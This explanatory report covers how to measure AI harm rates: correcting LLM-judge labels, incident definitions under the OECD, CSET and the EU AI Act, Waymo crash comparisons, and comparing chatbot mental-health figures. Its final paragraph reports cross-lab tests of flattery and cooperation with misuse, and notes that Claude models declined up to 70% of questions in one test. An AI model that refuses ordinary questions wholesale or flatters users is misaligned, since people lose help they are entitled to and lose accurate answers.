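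Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, found evidence that psychiatrists rate replies differently because they take different approaches. Three psychiatrists used the same instructions to rate 360 model replies on eight factors. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the 0.40 that researchers usually consider the minimum. They disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm. In interviews, they explained their ratings by coherent but conflicting priorities: safety, keeping the person engaged, or cultural context. If one psychiatrist gives a reply 1 out of 5 and another gives it 5, the average of 3 matches neither opinion.

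The study included only three psychiatrists, so it can't show how common such conflicts are, and other clinicians have agreed much more closely. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians who used a set scoring guide on simulated conversations about suicide risk were generally consistent. The clinicians who reviewed Ash's conversations agreed 97% of the time, but they mostly had to decide whether a conversation contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm, which is a narrower question than whether a reply was good. Where clinicians have different standards, researchers could publish a separate failure rate for each one, because a model that fails 4% of the time by one standard and 15% by another doesn't have a single true failure rate in between.

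### Correcting a rate with human labels

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, turned the Rogan–Gladen formula into a procedure for language-model labels. The model labels a large set of transcripts, and people label a smaller calibration set that the model has also labelled. Comparing the two sets of labels on the calibration set gives estimates of the sensitivity and specificity, which researchers put into the formula. They then calculate a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in those estimates. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the standard error of the corrected rate is:

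*SE* = √[ *M*(1 − *M*)/*n* + (1 − *T*)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀ + *T*² × *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁ ] ÷ (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of transcripts in the large set, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of non-cases and cases in the calibration set. Labelling more transcripts with the model shrinks only the first term. In simulations with a judge of 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, the usual confidence interval almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected one contained it about 95% of the time.

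For McBain's broad rate, the approximate counts give a margin of ±2.9 percentage points, so the corrected interval runs from zero to about 2.7%. That is about 25 times as wide as the published interval, and it still depends on the 95% specificity applying to the full collection.

With this method, the calibration set can contain a larger share of cases than ordinary traffic, which is useful when cases are rare. But the model's error rates must be the same in the calibration set and ordinary traffic, and they won't be if the calibration set has unusually difficult conversations. Another method, prediction-powered inference, starts with the model's rate in the large set and adds the difference between the human and model rates in the labelled sample. For McBain's data, that gives 4.90% + (10.5% − 13.8%), or about 1.6%. This method assumes the sample is representative, and Lee and colleagues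 show that it becomes biased when the share of cases differs between the labelled sample and the large set.

Correcting for classifier errors can substantially change a measured rate even when the problem is common. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) applied such a correction to 2,977 British police incident logs. The estimated share with evidence of mental ill health fell from 29.4% to 22.9%, with an interval from 19.4% to 26.7%.

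When harm is very rare, estimating the specificity precisely enough is impractical. In the example with 1 true case in 10,000 and 99% specificity, people would have to label about 16 million non-cases to estimate the true rate to within half its value. Checking the flagged conversations directly takes far less labeling. If people read a random 2,000 of the 10,098 flagged conversations, they would find about 20 true cases and could estimate that the full set of flags contains 99, give or take about 40.

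*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) used this approach on chat messages that a word list had flagged as abusive, with a language model doing most of the checking. Only 1.3% of the hate speech flags were correct, and accounting for the errors cut the measured rate from 0.010% to 0.0002% or less. The researchers excluded hate speech from their interpretation.

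Checking only flagged items can't reveal the harmful ones that a classifier missed, so Dobi and colleagues give every item some chance of selection, with a higher chance for items that an existing safety model scores as risky. If a risky item is 20 times as likely to enter the sample, it counts for one-twentieth as much in the final rate. This method put 6 to 11 times as many violations in Pinterest's samples without biasing the estimate towards risky content. People also check a random part of each sample, so that the measured error rates reflect what users see. An AI company could sample conversations the same way, though a harmful conversation that its safety model scored as harmless would still be unlikely to be selected.

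## Incident registers and crash reports

Classifiers search conversations that a company already holds, while incident registers list events that someone outside the company noticed, usually a journalist. Registers can include harm that leaves no trace in a chat log, such as a wrongful arrest, but they have no denominator, such as total uses. Driving automation is one of the few areas of AI where researchers have both crash reports and miles driven, so they can calculate a rate.

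### How the OECD, CSET and the EU define an incident

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its definitions in 2024. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm can be to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. Health includes mental health, and harm to property includes damage to a company's reputation.

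A serious incident involves a death or serious harm of one of these kinds. The OECD leaves each country to decide what "serious" means. A hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to" an incident, which includes near misses.

The framework from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses "AI harm" for both harm and the potential for harm, provided that it is "directly linked" to an AI system's behaviour. Users label each case as harm that occurred or may occur, and as tangible (observable and verifiable) or intangible. The framework doesn't yet grade severity. Users also have to work out the detailed rules themselves, so two registers could both follow the framework and still count different events.

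The EU AI Act's Article 73 requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The Act's definition is close to the OECD's definition of a serious incident and includes the words "directly or indirectly". The OECD requires a serious violation of rights, but the EU definition, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, requires only "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". Read literally, the EU definition could cover one discriminatory rejection of a job applicant but might not cover a broken wrist. Disruption of infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible, which seems to exclude a power cut that engineers fix within an hour.

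The word "indirectly" makes both definitions broad. Standard Intelligence, a company that publishes guidance on the Act, considers it a serious incident if a doctor relies on a faulty AI analysis and a patient comes to harm, even though the doctor made the final decision. Neither definition specifies how much the AI must have contributed. CSET's "directly linked" is narrower, but people might disagree about whether it covers the doctor's case.

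Under the published Act, Article 73 applies from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of the rules for high-risk systems, which could delay reporting in practice. The Commission had already published draft guidance on Article 73 and invited comments until November 7, 2025. According to the law firm Hunton, the draft's examples of an incident or malfunction include misclassifications, large drops in accuracy and system downtime. These events count as serious incidents only if they lead to one of the harms on the Act's list.

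A general-purpose chatbot may not be a high-risk system under the Act. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, describes a separate duty to report serious incidents, which applies to companies that make the most capable general-purpose models. The Commission has published a template for these companies' reports and says that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

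### One wrong answer under each definition

Suppose a woman with epilepsy asks a chatbot whether she can halve her medication, which makes her drowsy, and the chatbot wrongly says this is safe. The table gives three possible outcomes.

| What happens next | OECD | CSET | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pharmacist corrects the advice in time | Hazard | Harm that may occur | Not a serious incident |
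| She halves the dose, has a brief seizure and bruises her arm | Incident | Tangible harm that occurred | Probably not a serious incident |
| She halves the dose and dies during a seizure | Serious incident | Tangible harm that occurred | Serious incident |

The CSET column depends on the link being direct, which is debatable because the woman herself decided to change the dose. CSET puts her death in the same category as the bruise because its framework has no severity levels. The EU column shows only whether the event meets the definition. If the chatbot isn't a high-risk system, Article 73 doesn't require anyone to report even the death.

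Suppose 100 people get the same wrong answer. A pharmacist corrects the error for 90 of them, nine have a minor injury and one dies. Under the OECD's definitions, there are 10 incidents, one of them serious, and 90 hazards. Under the EU's definition, there is one serious incident. A register based on CSET's framework could report either 10 or 100 cases of AI harm, depending on whether it includes potential harm.

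A real register might contain none of these cases, because people with epilepsy sometimes die during seizures without having received bad advice, and a doctor or coroner may have no reason to look at the patient's phone.

### The OECD monitor's entry on the Danish study

The OECD also runs the online monitor that contains the entry on the Danish psychiatric records. A language model wrote that entry, including the claim that chatbot use "has directly led" to worse mental health and suicides. The page carries a warning not to report its contents as the OECD's official views.

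The OECD monitor's entry classifies the event as an incident rather than a hazard because the study "provides evidence of realized harm, not just potential risk". But the Danish researchers had warned that the clinicians' notes were not evidence of causation. The entry's references to suicides and legal action probably come from the news articles it summarizes.

The OECD's categories are part of the problem. An incident is an event in which AI led to harm, and a hazard is an event that could lead to harm. Neither describes a patient who is certainly ill but whose illness may have had nothing to do with a chatbot. Drug safety assessors can call such a case "possible". A register with a category for suspected incidents could have included the Danish study without overstating its findings.

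The entry also records one incident for a study that identified 38 patients. Another entry might cover a single patient, or a faulty product that affected thousands. Counting entries therefore doesn't give the number of people harmed, even if every entry is accurate.

### Rising counts and rising rates

The AI Incident Database is a crowd-sourced register of news stories about AI. On October 13, 2025, it contained 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) states that reported incidents rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that more were reported in the first ten months of 2025 than in all of 2024.

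The number of entries depends on three things:

entries = amount of use × harmful events per use × share of events that get an entry

Growth of 50% a year for two years multiplies the number of entries by 2.25. If AI use tripled over that time and the share of harmful events with an entry stayed the same, the rate of harmful events per use fell by 25%. If use doubled instead, the rate rose by 12.5%. If use doubled and journalists also became twice as likely to cover each event, the rate fell by 44%. The number of entries alone is not enough to tell which of these happened.

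Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told Booth that the rise partly reflects greater media scrutiny. Atherton also said that news coverage captures only a fraction of the harm people experience. The database may therefore omit most incidents and still show them increasing faster than they are.

The database combines multiple reports of the same event into one incident, however large the event. Booth cites an estimate that xAI's chatbot Grok was producing 6,700 sexualized images an hour in early January 2026. That hourly figure is more than five times the total number of incidents in the database three months earlier.

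Abraham and colleagues compared the database with California's records of self-driving car collisions. The state requires companies that test self-driving cars on its roads to report their collisions and mileage. From January 2019 to February 2025, the database had at most four self-driving incidents a month, while the state recorded as many as 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.12, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Allowing for reporting delays of up to six months raised the correlation to at most 0.20.

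Some of the mismatch comes from different severity thresholds, because California's records include collisions with minor damage, which newspapers have no reason to cover. The database did include the most consequential events, such as the October 2023 incident that led to Cruise's withdrawal from the robotaxi business. But it gave almost no indication of whether collisions were becoming more common.

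Adjusting for mileage can also change how a trend looks. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the monthly number of self-driving incidents in the database was roughly flat. The number per million miles appeared to fall as companies drove more, but the fall was small enough to be due to chance.

Statements from a register can gain authority as others repeat them. In 2026 the AI Incident Database published a blog post with the line "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model". Abraham and colleagues describe how, four days later, the *Guardian* ran a headline that attributed a similar claim to a "study".

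### What counts as a crash

The main American source on self-driving crashes is a 2021 order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. It originally required companies to report any crash on a public road that caused injury, death or any property damage, however slight. Under this rule, it counted as a crash if a car scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot.

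The regulator's changes to the order took effect on June 16, 2025. The Automotive Service Association, a trade group for repair shops, said that companies no longer have to report self-driving crashes with less than $1,000 of damage. Other outcomes still trigger a report, including a death, an airbag deployment, a tow-away or a collision with a pedestrian. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) wrote that companies now have five days, rather than one, to file the most urgent reports. According to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025), a company no longer has to report a crash that another company has already reported.

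The damage threshold and the end of duplicate reports could both reduce the number of reports without making any car safer. An analyst who compared the first half of 2025 with the second could mistake that drop for an improvement in safety. The later deadline changes only when reports arrive, but it could make the most recent month look safer than it was.

Crash counts also depend on how close to impact the system must have been in use. Under the federal order, a company must report a qualifying crash if the system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before it. Tesla's published method for its driver-assistance software uses a five-second window. If the software switches off ten seconds before such a crash, the crash counts under the federal rule but not under Tesla's.

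The longer window includes some crashes that a driver caused after taking over, while the shorter one can miss crashes in which the software left the driver in a bad position. The choice matters much less for a robotaxi with no driver to take over.

Researchers also have to choose between counting every crash a car is involved in and counting only those it caused. A robotaxi that another car hits from behind at a red light is involved but not at fault. Counting every crash avoids arguments about blame and includes crashes that a car helps to cause by braking without warning. Counting only the crashes a car caused is closer to what most people mean by harm caused by AI, but someone has to judge who was at fault.

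Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, found that Waymo's driverless cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often per mile than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. Waymo's advantage is much larger for crashes in which its car did the hitting. The 40% reduction also counts against the theory that robotaxis avoid hitting others by braking so abruptly that others hit them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that another team also found substantial reductions when it compared insurance claims for damage to other people, a measure closer to fault.

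### How Waymo compares with human drivers

Teoh and two co-authors published their study through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. They wanted to compare crashes in the federal reports with crashes in police records, but the federal reports include many scrapes that no driver would report to the police. After removing duplicates and events that weren't crashes, they had 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 involving Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and other companies. They read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it.

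Only 22% of the crashes passed this test. A crash passed if an airbag deployed, but not if someone complained of pain and then left the scene, because the researchers judged a police report unlikely in that case. Of the crashes that passed, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, which travelled about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers in the same places. That is a 68% reduction, but with only 64 crashes, and allowing only for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%.

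Without the filter, Waymo would have looked worse than human drivers. If 22% of its driverless crashes passed the filter, as for the whole group, its unfiltered rate was about 5.8 crashes per million miles, 43% above the human rate.

Waymo's own researchers compared several levels of crash severity over the company's first 7.1 million driverless miles (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*).

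| Crashes counted | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported to the police | 2.1 | 4.68 | 55% |
| Any reported injury, using police records for humans | 0.41 | 1.92 | 79% |
| Any reported injury, adding unreported human crashes | 0.41 | 2.80 | 85% |

These rates come from the first version of the paper. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* gives the 2024 version's reduction as 80%, not 85%. A later journal article, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

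Waymo also updates its results on its website. The trade newsletter EVwire reported the figures for more than 220 million miles up to March 2026, which include the percentage reduction in crashes and the number of crashes avoided. Dividing the number avoided by the percentage reduction gives the number of crashes expected of human drivers, and subtracting the number avoided from that total gives Waymo's own number.

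| Crashes counted | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | About 862 | About 155 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment | About 373 | About 67 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | About 48 | About 3 | 94% |

The 94% reduction is based on about three crashes. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 82% to 99%, assuming the expected number is right, so these data don't show that Waymo prevents a larger share of serious injuries than of minor ones.

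The number of crashes avoided keeps growing even when the cars get no safer. Waymo reported 544 injury crashes avoided in early 2026. EVwire's figure for March was 707, and Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reported 841 in September. The reduction in injury crashes was 82% each time, so the count rose by more than half because the cars had driven more miles.

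### Correcting for unreported human crashes

Robotaxi companies report nearly all their crashes, because their sensors detect almost every contact and the law requires a report. Human drivers often don't. Kusano and colleagues cite national estimates that 32% of injury crashes and 60% of crashes with only property damage never reach the police. If *W* is Waymo's rate, *H* is the human rate in police records and *u* is the share of human crashes that go unreported, then:

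reduction = 1 − *W* × (1 − *u*) ÷ *H*

Over the 7.1 million miles, Waymo's injury crash rate is 79% lower than the human rate with no correction for underreporting, 85% lower if 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, and 89% lower if half do. Waymo's advantage is therefore large whatever share goes unreported. The correction has more effect on the ratio of the human rate to Waymo's, which rises from 4.7 with no correction to 6.8 if 32% go unreported.

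The correction matters much more for minor crashes. Police records give 1.92 injury crashes and 2.76 damage-only crashes per million miles. Adding the unreported ones gives:

1.92 ÷ 0.68 + 2.76 ÷ 0.40 ≈ 9.7

This is about twice the 4.68 in the police records, mostly because it includes an estimate of unreported crashes. Other methods give very different rates. For San Francisco, Kusano and colleagues used two human benchmarks: 10.5 crashes per million miles, based on corrected police records, and 64.9, from a fleet of mostly ride-hailing cars fitted with recording equipment. A robotaxi with 20 minor crashes per million miles would have nearly twice the human rate by the first benchmark and less than a third of it by the second. The researchers called their results for crashes of any severity inconclusive.

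Inconsistencies in what gets reported to the police may also explain why the IIHS study found a smaller difference between Waymo and human crash rates in San Francisco than in Phoenix or Los Angeles, as Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested. According to the institute's summary, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, based on few crashes.

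Kusano's benchmarks support that explanation. In San Francisco, 68% of human drivers' crashes in the police records involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix. This is probably because minor crashes in San Francisco rarely get into the records, since drivers there are unlikely to be so much worse at avoiding injury once they crash. The missing crashes lower the human rate and make Waymo look worse by comparison. San Francisco's streets may also be harder for Waymo's cars.

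### Criticisms of the comparisons

Waymo employees carried out most of the early comparisons, and the company has an obvious interest in the result. The IIHS study answers much of this criticism, since it used its own assessment of the crash reports and still found a large reduction. But it relied on Waymo for the mileage. If the company had overstated its miles by 10%, its true crash rate would be 10% higher than the study's estimate.

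Robotaxis often drive without passengers, so fewer people can be injured in a crash. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported this as a limitation of the IIHS study, and it could account for part of the study's 81% reduction in injury crashes. It explains the 68% reduction much less easily, because that figure counts crashes that do enough damage even if the car is empty.

According to the same article, Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the study, although freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. The results therefore cover only ordinary streets and don't show how safe Waymo is at high speed. Kusano's team left freeways out of the human benchmarks as well, which makes the comparison fair.

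Some critics object to the benchmark because human drivers include people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Streetsblog called the human standard "way too low" in a headline. If sober, attentive drivers crashed half as often as the average driver, using them as the benchmark would lower the IIHS human rate from 4.06 to 2.03 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction from 68% to 37%. The average driver is still the right benchmark for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace typical car journeys, but an attentive driver is a better one for deciding how good a robotaxi ought to be. Kusano and colleagues accept that a crash rate below the human average does not prove that a system is free of unreasonable risk.

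These results can't be extended to other companies. The federal order requires crash reports but not mileage, and among the companies in the IIHS study only Waymo published its driverless miles. IIHS counted ten police-reportable crashes involving Zoox vehicles but couldn't calculate a rate. Human drivers, at 4.06 crashes per million miles, would have ten crashes in about 2.5 million miles. If Zoox had driven 10 million miles, its cars would have crashed about a quarter as often as people do, and if it had driven 1 million, about two and a half times as often.

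## Making rates comparable across studies and labs

OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of Claude conversations, and Danish researchers found notes compatible with harm from chatbots in the records of 0.07% of psychiatric patients. These rates are similar in size, but they measure different outcomes among users, conversations and psychiatric patients respectively, so they are not three estimates of how common one problem is.

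| | ChatGPT | Claude | Danish patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Possible signs of a mental health emergency | A conversation that could distort the user's beliefs | A clinician's note compatible with a chatbot having contributed to a patient's problems |
| Severity | Emergencies related to psychosis or mania | The top level of four | Any |
| Attribution | None | None | A chatbot is a possible cause |
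| Window | One week | One conversation | 33 months |
| Ascertainment | Detection system of unpublished accuracy | Language model, after a screen by a smaller one | Word search, then two readers |
| Denominator | Users active in the week | Conversations | Patients with at least one contact with the services |
| Type of figure | Signs of distress | Harm potential | Suspected harm, with some harm potential |

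### Differences that arithmetic can remove

Time windows are the easiest to align. The Danish figure covers 145 weeks and the ChatGPT figure covers one. If each of the 38 Danish patients had problems for a single week, an average week had about 0.26 cases among 53,974 patients, a rate of 0.0005%. If the problems lasted 12 weeks on average, the weekly rate was about 0.006%. Both rates are well below ChatGPT's 0.07%, which the 145-week Danish figure matched. The Danish weekly estimates are rough, because many patients were not in contact with the services for the whole period. They are also probably far too low. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, called the recorded cases "the tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's press release.

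Readers can also change the severity threshold of the Claude figure, because Anthropic published the share of conversations at each level. Including moderate cases raises the figure from 0.076% to 0.48%. Readers can't adjust the ChatGPT figure this way because OpenAI published a rate only for possible emergencies, even though its written categories include less serious signs, such as isolated delusions.

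Anthropic hasn't published the number needed to convert Claude's rate per conversation into a rate per user. If the average user had five conversations that week, the severe conversations could have come from as many as 0.38% of users, or from far fewer if the same people had several severe ones each. Anthropic could determine the rate per user by counting accounts.

### Differences that need new data

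No formula can convert a rate of conversations that show signs of distress into a rate of conversations with harm potential. If a man in a manic episode asks a chatbot about his plan to save the world and gets a careful reply, the conversation may count under OpenAI's definition but not under Anthropic's. If a healthy user asks about a rental dispute and gets invented legal cases, the conversation could count under Anthropic's definition, since "fabricated information" meets the severe criterion, but not under OpenAI's. Researchers would have to apply both definitions to the same set of conversations to learn how often they overlap.

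Comparing OpenAI's figures with the Claude study's rate of severe user vulnerability makes more sense than comparing 0.07% with 0.076%. Sharma's team rated how vulnerable each user seemed, and about one conversation in 300 (0.33%) reached the severe level, which covers acute crises and imminent safety concerns. OpenAI's figures for psychosis, mania and suicidal planning together cover between 0.15% and 0.22% of weekly users, depending on how many people are in both groups. The comparison is still imperfect because OpenAI's rate is per user and the Claude study's is per conversation, and a severe crisis need not involve psychosis or suicide.

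Attributing harm to chatbots also requires new data. None of the three teams compared chatbot users with similar non-users, so nobody can calculate excess risk from their figures.

### How researchers reconciled two hospital studies

Medical researchers once faced a similar puzzle and solved much of it. Two teams reviewed the records of patients admitted to hospitals in 1992, one in Australia and the other in Utah and Colorado, and counted injuries caused by medical care. They called these injuries adverse events, though in drug trials that term also covers events with other causes. The Australian team found them in 16.6% of admissions and the American team in 2.9%. The samples were similar in size, and in both studies nurses screened the records and doctors then reviewed the ones the nurses had picked out.

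Investigators from both studies then compared their methods and described five differences in *A comparison of iatrogenic injury studies in Australia and the USA I* (Thomas, Studdert and colleagues, 2000).

| Choice | Australia | Utah and Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Records linked to an earlier admission | Nurses referred all of them | Nurses applied time limits that depended on age |
| Confidence that care caused the injury | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
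| Doctors reviewing each record | Two | One |
| Injuries counted | All those associated with the admission | Only those needed for an annual incidence |
| Types of injury | Some extra types | Narrower list |

When Thomas's team analysed the Australian data by the American rules, the comparable rates were 10.6% for Australia and 3.2% for the United States. The ratio between the two countries' rates fell from 5.7 to 3.3, and the gap shrank from 13.7 to 7.4 percentage points.

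The team could apply the stricter American rules to the Australian data because the Australian study had used a broader definition and recorded enough detail about each injury. Applying the Australian rules to the American data would probably have meant going back to the hospital records, since doubtful cases that reviewers never wrote down can't be added to the count later.

Thomas's team thought the remaining gap might reflect worse care in Australia, or differences in how doctors wrote their notes and how reviewers judged them. *A Comparison of Iatrogenic Injury Studies in Australia and the USA II* (Runciman, Webb and colleagues, 2000) investigated the gap by sorting the injuries into 98 categories and comparing how serious they were. In both studies, 0.3% of admissions involved an injury that led to death, and 1.7% involved one that led to major disability. Injuries that led to minor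 disability were six times as common in the Australian study.

The two countries therefore had about the same rate of serious injury, and nearly all the remaining gap came from minor injuries. Runciman and colleagues found no definite difference in the quality of care. They suspected that the American reviewers had left out certain kinds of problem more often, and that hospitals in the two countries had different thresholds for admitting and discharging patients.

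Both teams had reasonable grounds for their choices. In *The human element of adverse events*, Vincent (1999) attributes the high Australian rate partly to an interest in the quality of care in general, rather than in negligence and compensation. A hospital trying to improve needs to know about minor injuries, which mostly don't matter to a lawyer estimating the cost of claims. The study method can affect the measured rate as much as the country does. In *An analysis of the causes of adverse events*, Wilson, Harrison and colleagues (1999) cite a rate of 3.7% from the Harvard study on which the Australian one was modeled, and 17% from a later study that used an observational method.

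### Grading severity

Hospital researchers had to reconcile their studies after collecting the data. Medicine also has standards that researchers can adopt beforehand, and each covers a different part of a harm rate.

Cancer researchers grade side effects with the Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE), a list of medical problems from the US National Cancer Institute. Grade 1 is mild, grade 2 moderate, grade 3 severe, grade 4 life-threatening and grade 5 death, and most problems have their own written criteria for each grade. For psychosis, for example, disorganized speech is grade 2, paranoia that doesn't require a hospital stay is grade 3, and a threat to harm oneself or someone else is grade 4. Trials commonly report how many patients had a problem of grade 3 or higher, so readers can compare drugs that different teams tested.

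The grade doesn't depend on the cause, which investigators assess separately. Equally severe psychosis would get the same grade whether it came from the drug or clearly came from another illness. A single scale for "severe harm caused by the product" would merge the two judgements, so readers could not tell whether a rate fell because injuries became milder or because assessors became more sceptical about the cause.

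CTCAE grades apply to people, so chatbot researchers can't just assign them to transcripts. A "severe" rating in the Claude study describes a conversation, and the person who had it may be well, while someone with grade 4 psychosis could have a harmless conversation about train times. Researchers who interviewed users or read their medical records could use the grades directly.

### Levels of certainty

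Vaccine researchers often have to work with incomplete records. The Brighton Collaboration, an international network of vaccine safety researchers, writes case definitions with several levels of certainty. Its definition of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that causes weakness, works roughly as follows:

- Level 1 requires the typical pattern of weakness and lost reflexes, with support from both nerve tests and spinal fluid.
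- Level 2 requires the same pattern, with support from one of those tests.
- Level 3 requires only the pattern.

The definition also has categories for reports with too little information and for events that turn out not to be cases. A hospital without equipment for nerve tests can still report level 3 cases, and researchers can compare its rate with the rate of cases at level 3 or better elsewhere. The levels describe how strong the evidence is that the illness occurred, not how ill the patient was or whether the vaccine was responsible.

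A similar definition for delusions that involve a chatbot might reserve level 1 for cases in which a psychiatrist examined the person and researchers read the conversations. Level 2 could require a psychiatrist's diagnosis and the patient's own description of the conversations, and level 3 could require a relative's account. Suppose one register has 10 cases at level 1, 40 at level 2 and 150 at level 3, while another has 30, 30 and 20. The first register has more cases in total (200 versus 80) but fewer at level 2 or better (50 versus 60), so a newspaper that compared only the totals would get the order wrong for the better-documented cases.

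### A checklist for reporting harm

Researchers also need to describe their methods fully enough for others to compare results. CONSORT is a checklist of what to report about a randomized trial. *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration* (Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues, 2023) adapts 13 of the checklist's items to cover harm and adds three new ones. It replaces a 2004 version that researchers had not applied consistently.

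A trial team that follows this guidance defines its measures of harm in advance and reports how and when it assessed them. It also explains any changes made after the trial began and describes how it identified harms it hadn't planned to measure. If the 2000 report of the VIGOR trial of Vioxx had included all this, readers would have known that the trial used different cut-off dates for counting heart attacks and stomach problems.

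The checklist lets researchers choose which harms to count, so two trials can follow it fully and still report rates that aren't comparable. Readers would at least be able to see that the trials counted different harms.

Few trials come close to meeting all the recommendations in the 2022 checklist. *Side-effects of mdma-assisted psychotherapy* applied it to eight trials, which met between 21% and 64% of the recommendations, with a median of 50%. Only three of the eight fully defined their outcomes and explained how and when they had assessed them. According to *Assessment of Harms Reporting Quality in Randomized Controlled Trials of Aesthetic Rhinoplasty*, 14 of 58 nose surgery trials did so. These scores show how much information is missing, but not that researchers ignored the checklist, because seven of the eight MDMA trials came out before it existed. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell,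 Chan and colleagues, 2025) has since added an item about how researchers defined and looked for harm to the main checklist, which more trial teams are likely to use than a separate extension.

### Common categories for chatbots

Nothing as detailed as CTCAE exists for chatbots yet. *A Risk Taxonomy for Evaluating AI-Powered Psychotherapy Agents* (2025) proposes risk categories for AI therapists, but it builds on questionnaires for ordinary psychotherapy, which differ in what they cover.

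Stanford Center for Digital Health's *AI Safety* reports that researchers, companies, policymakers and public health experts at a Stanford workshop also called for clearer categories of harm, more standardized measurement and closer coordination between companies, universities and regulators. They wanted researchers to distinguish harmful outcomes from the mechanisms that produce them and from the user's circumstances. If a 14-year-old stops seeing friends, for example, the outcome is isolation. A chatbot that flatters the child and discourages other friendships would be a mechanism, and bullying at school would be part of the circumstances. One lab might count the isolation and another the flattery, and both might call the result a rate of social harm.

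A more specific proposal is to report separate rates for crisis, clinical and everyday emotional conversations, the three tiers in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*. McBain's team wrote the paper partly in response to the contrast between OpenAI's estimate that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and Common Sense Media's finding that 72% of teenagers had used AI companions. With separate tiers, OpenAI's figure would fall under crisis and most of Common Sense Media's under everyday emotional or social use, so readers would be less likely to treat them as rival estimates.

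The tiers don't measure harm, and McBain's article gives no rates for them. Two labs could also draw the line between a crisis and a clinical conversation differently, so a usable standard would need worked examples of borderline cases, such as a user who mentions past suicidal thoughts while asking about the side effects of an antidepressant.

### Running the same classifier on the same conversations

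Labs could also share their classifiers. Sharma and colleagues published the full instructions they gave to the language model, so another company could use them on its own traffic. The instructions alone are not quite enough to reproduce a measurement, because the rate also depends on the model used. A different model might apply "questionable beliefs" more strictly than Anthropic's did.

Labs can measure how much their methods differ by running them on the same public conversations. Suppose Lab A and Lab B each run their own classifier on the same 100,000 conversations. Lab A's flags 200 and Lab B's flags 80, including 60 that both flag, so Lab A's method gives a rate 2.5 times as high. If Lab A then reports a rate of 0.15% for its own product and Lab B reports 0.10% for its own, dividing Lab A's figure by 2.5 gives 0.06%, and Lab A's product now appears to have the lower rate.

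However, the conversion factor of 2.5 could easily change with another mix of conversations, because the two classifiers largely detect different things. Lab B's classifier flagged only 60 of the 200 conversations that Lab A's flagged. It would be safer for each lab to run both classifiers on its own traffic and publish both rates, so that readers could compare rates from the same classifier without converting them.

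Public transcripts are better for comparing classifiers than for comparing chatbots. Running Anthropic's classifier on WildChat would show how often ChatGPT's replies could have distorted someone's beliefs, but it would show nothing about Claude. To compare chatbots, researchers could ask each company's model to write the next reply at a fixed point in each transcript. They could not replay the whole conversation, because a user who got a different answer early on would have written something else afterwards.

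In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, and they published the results that August. The tests covered behaviour such as flattery, false answers and cooperation with misuse, but did not measure harm to users. In OpenAI's tests for false answers, Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined far fewer but made more errors.

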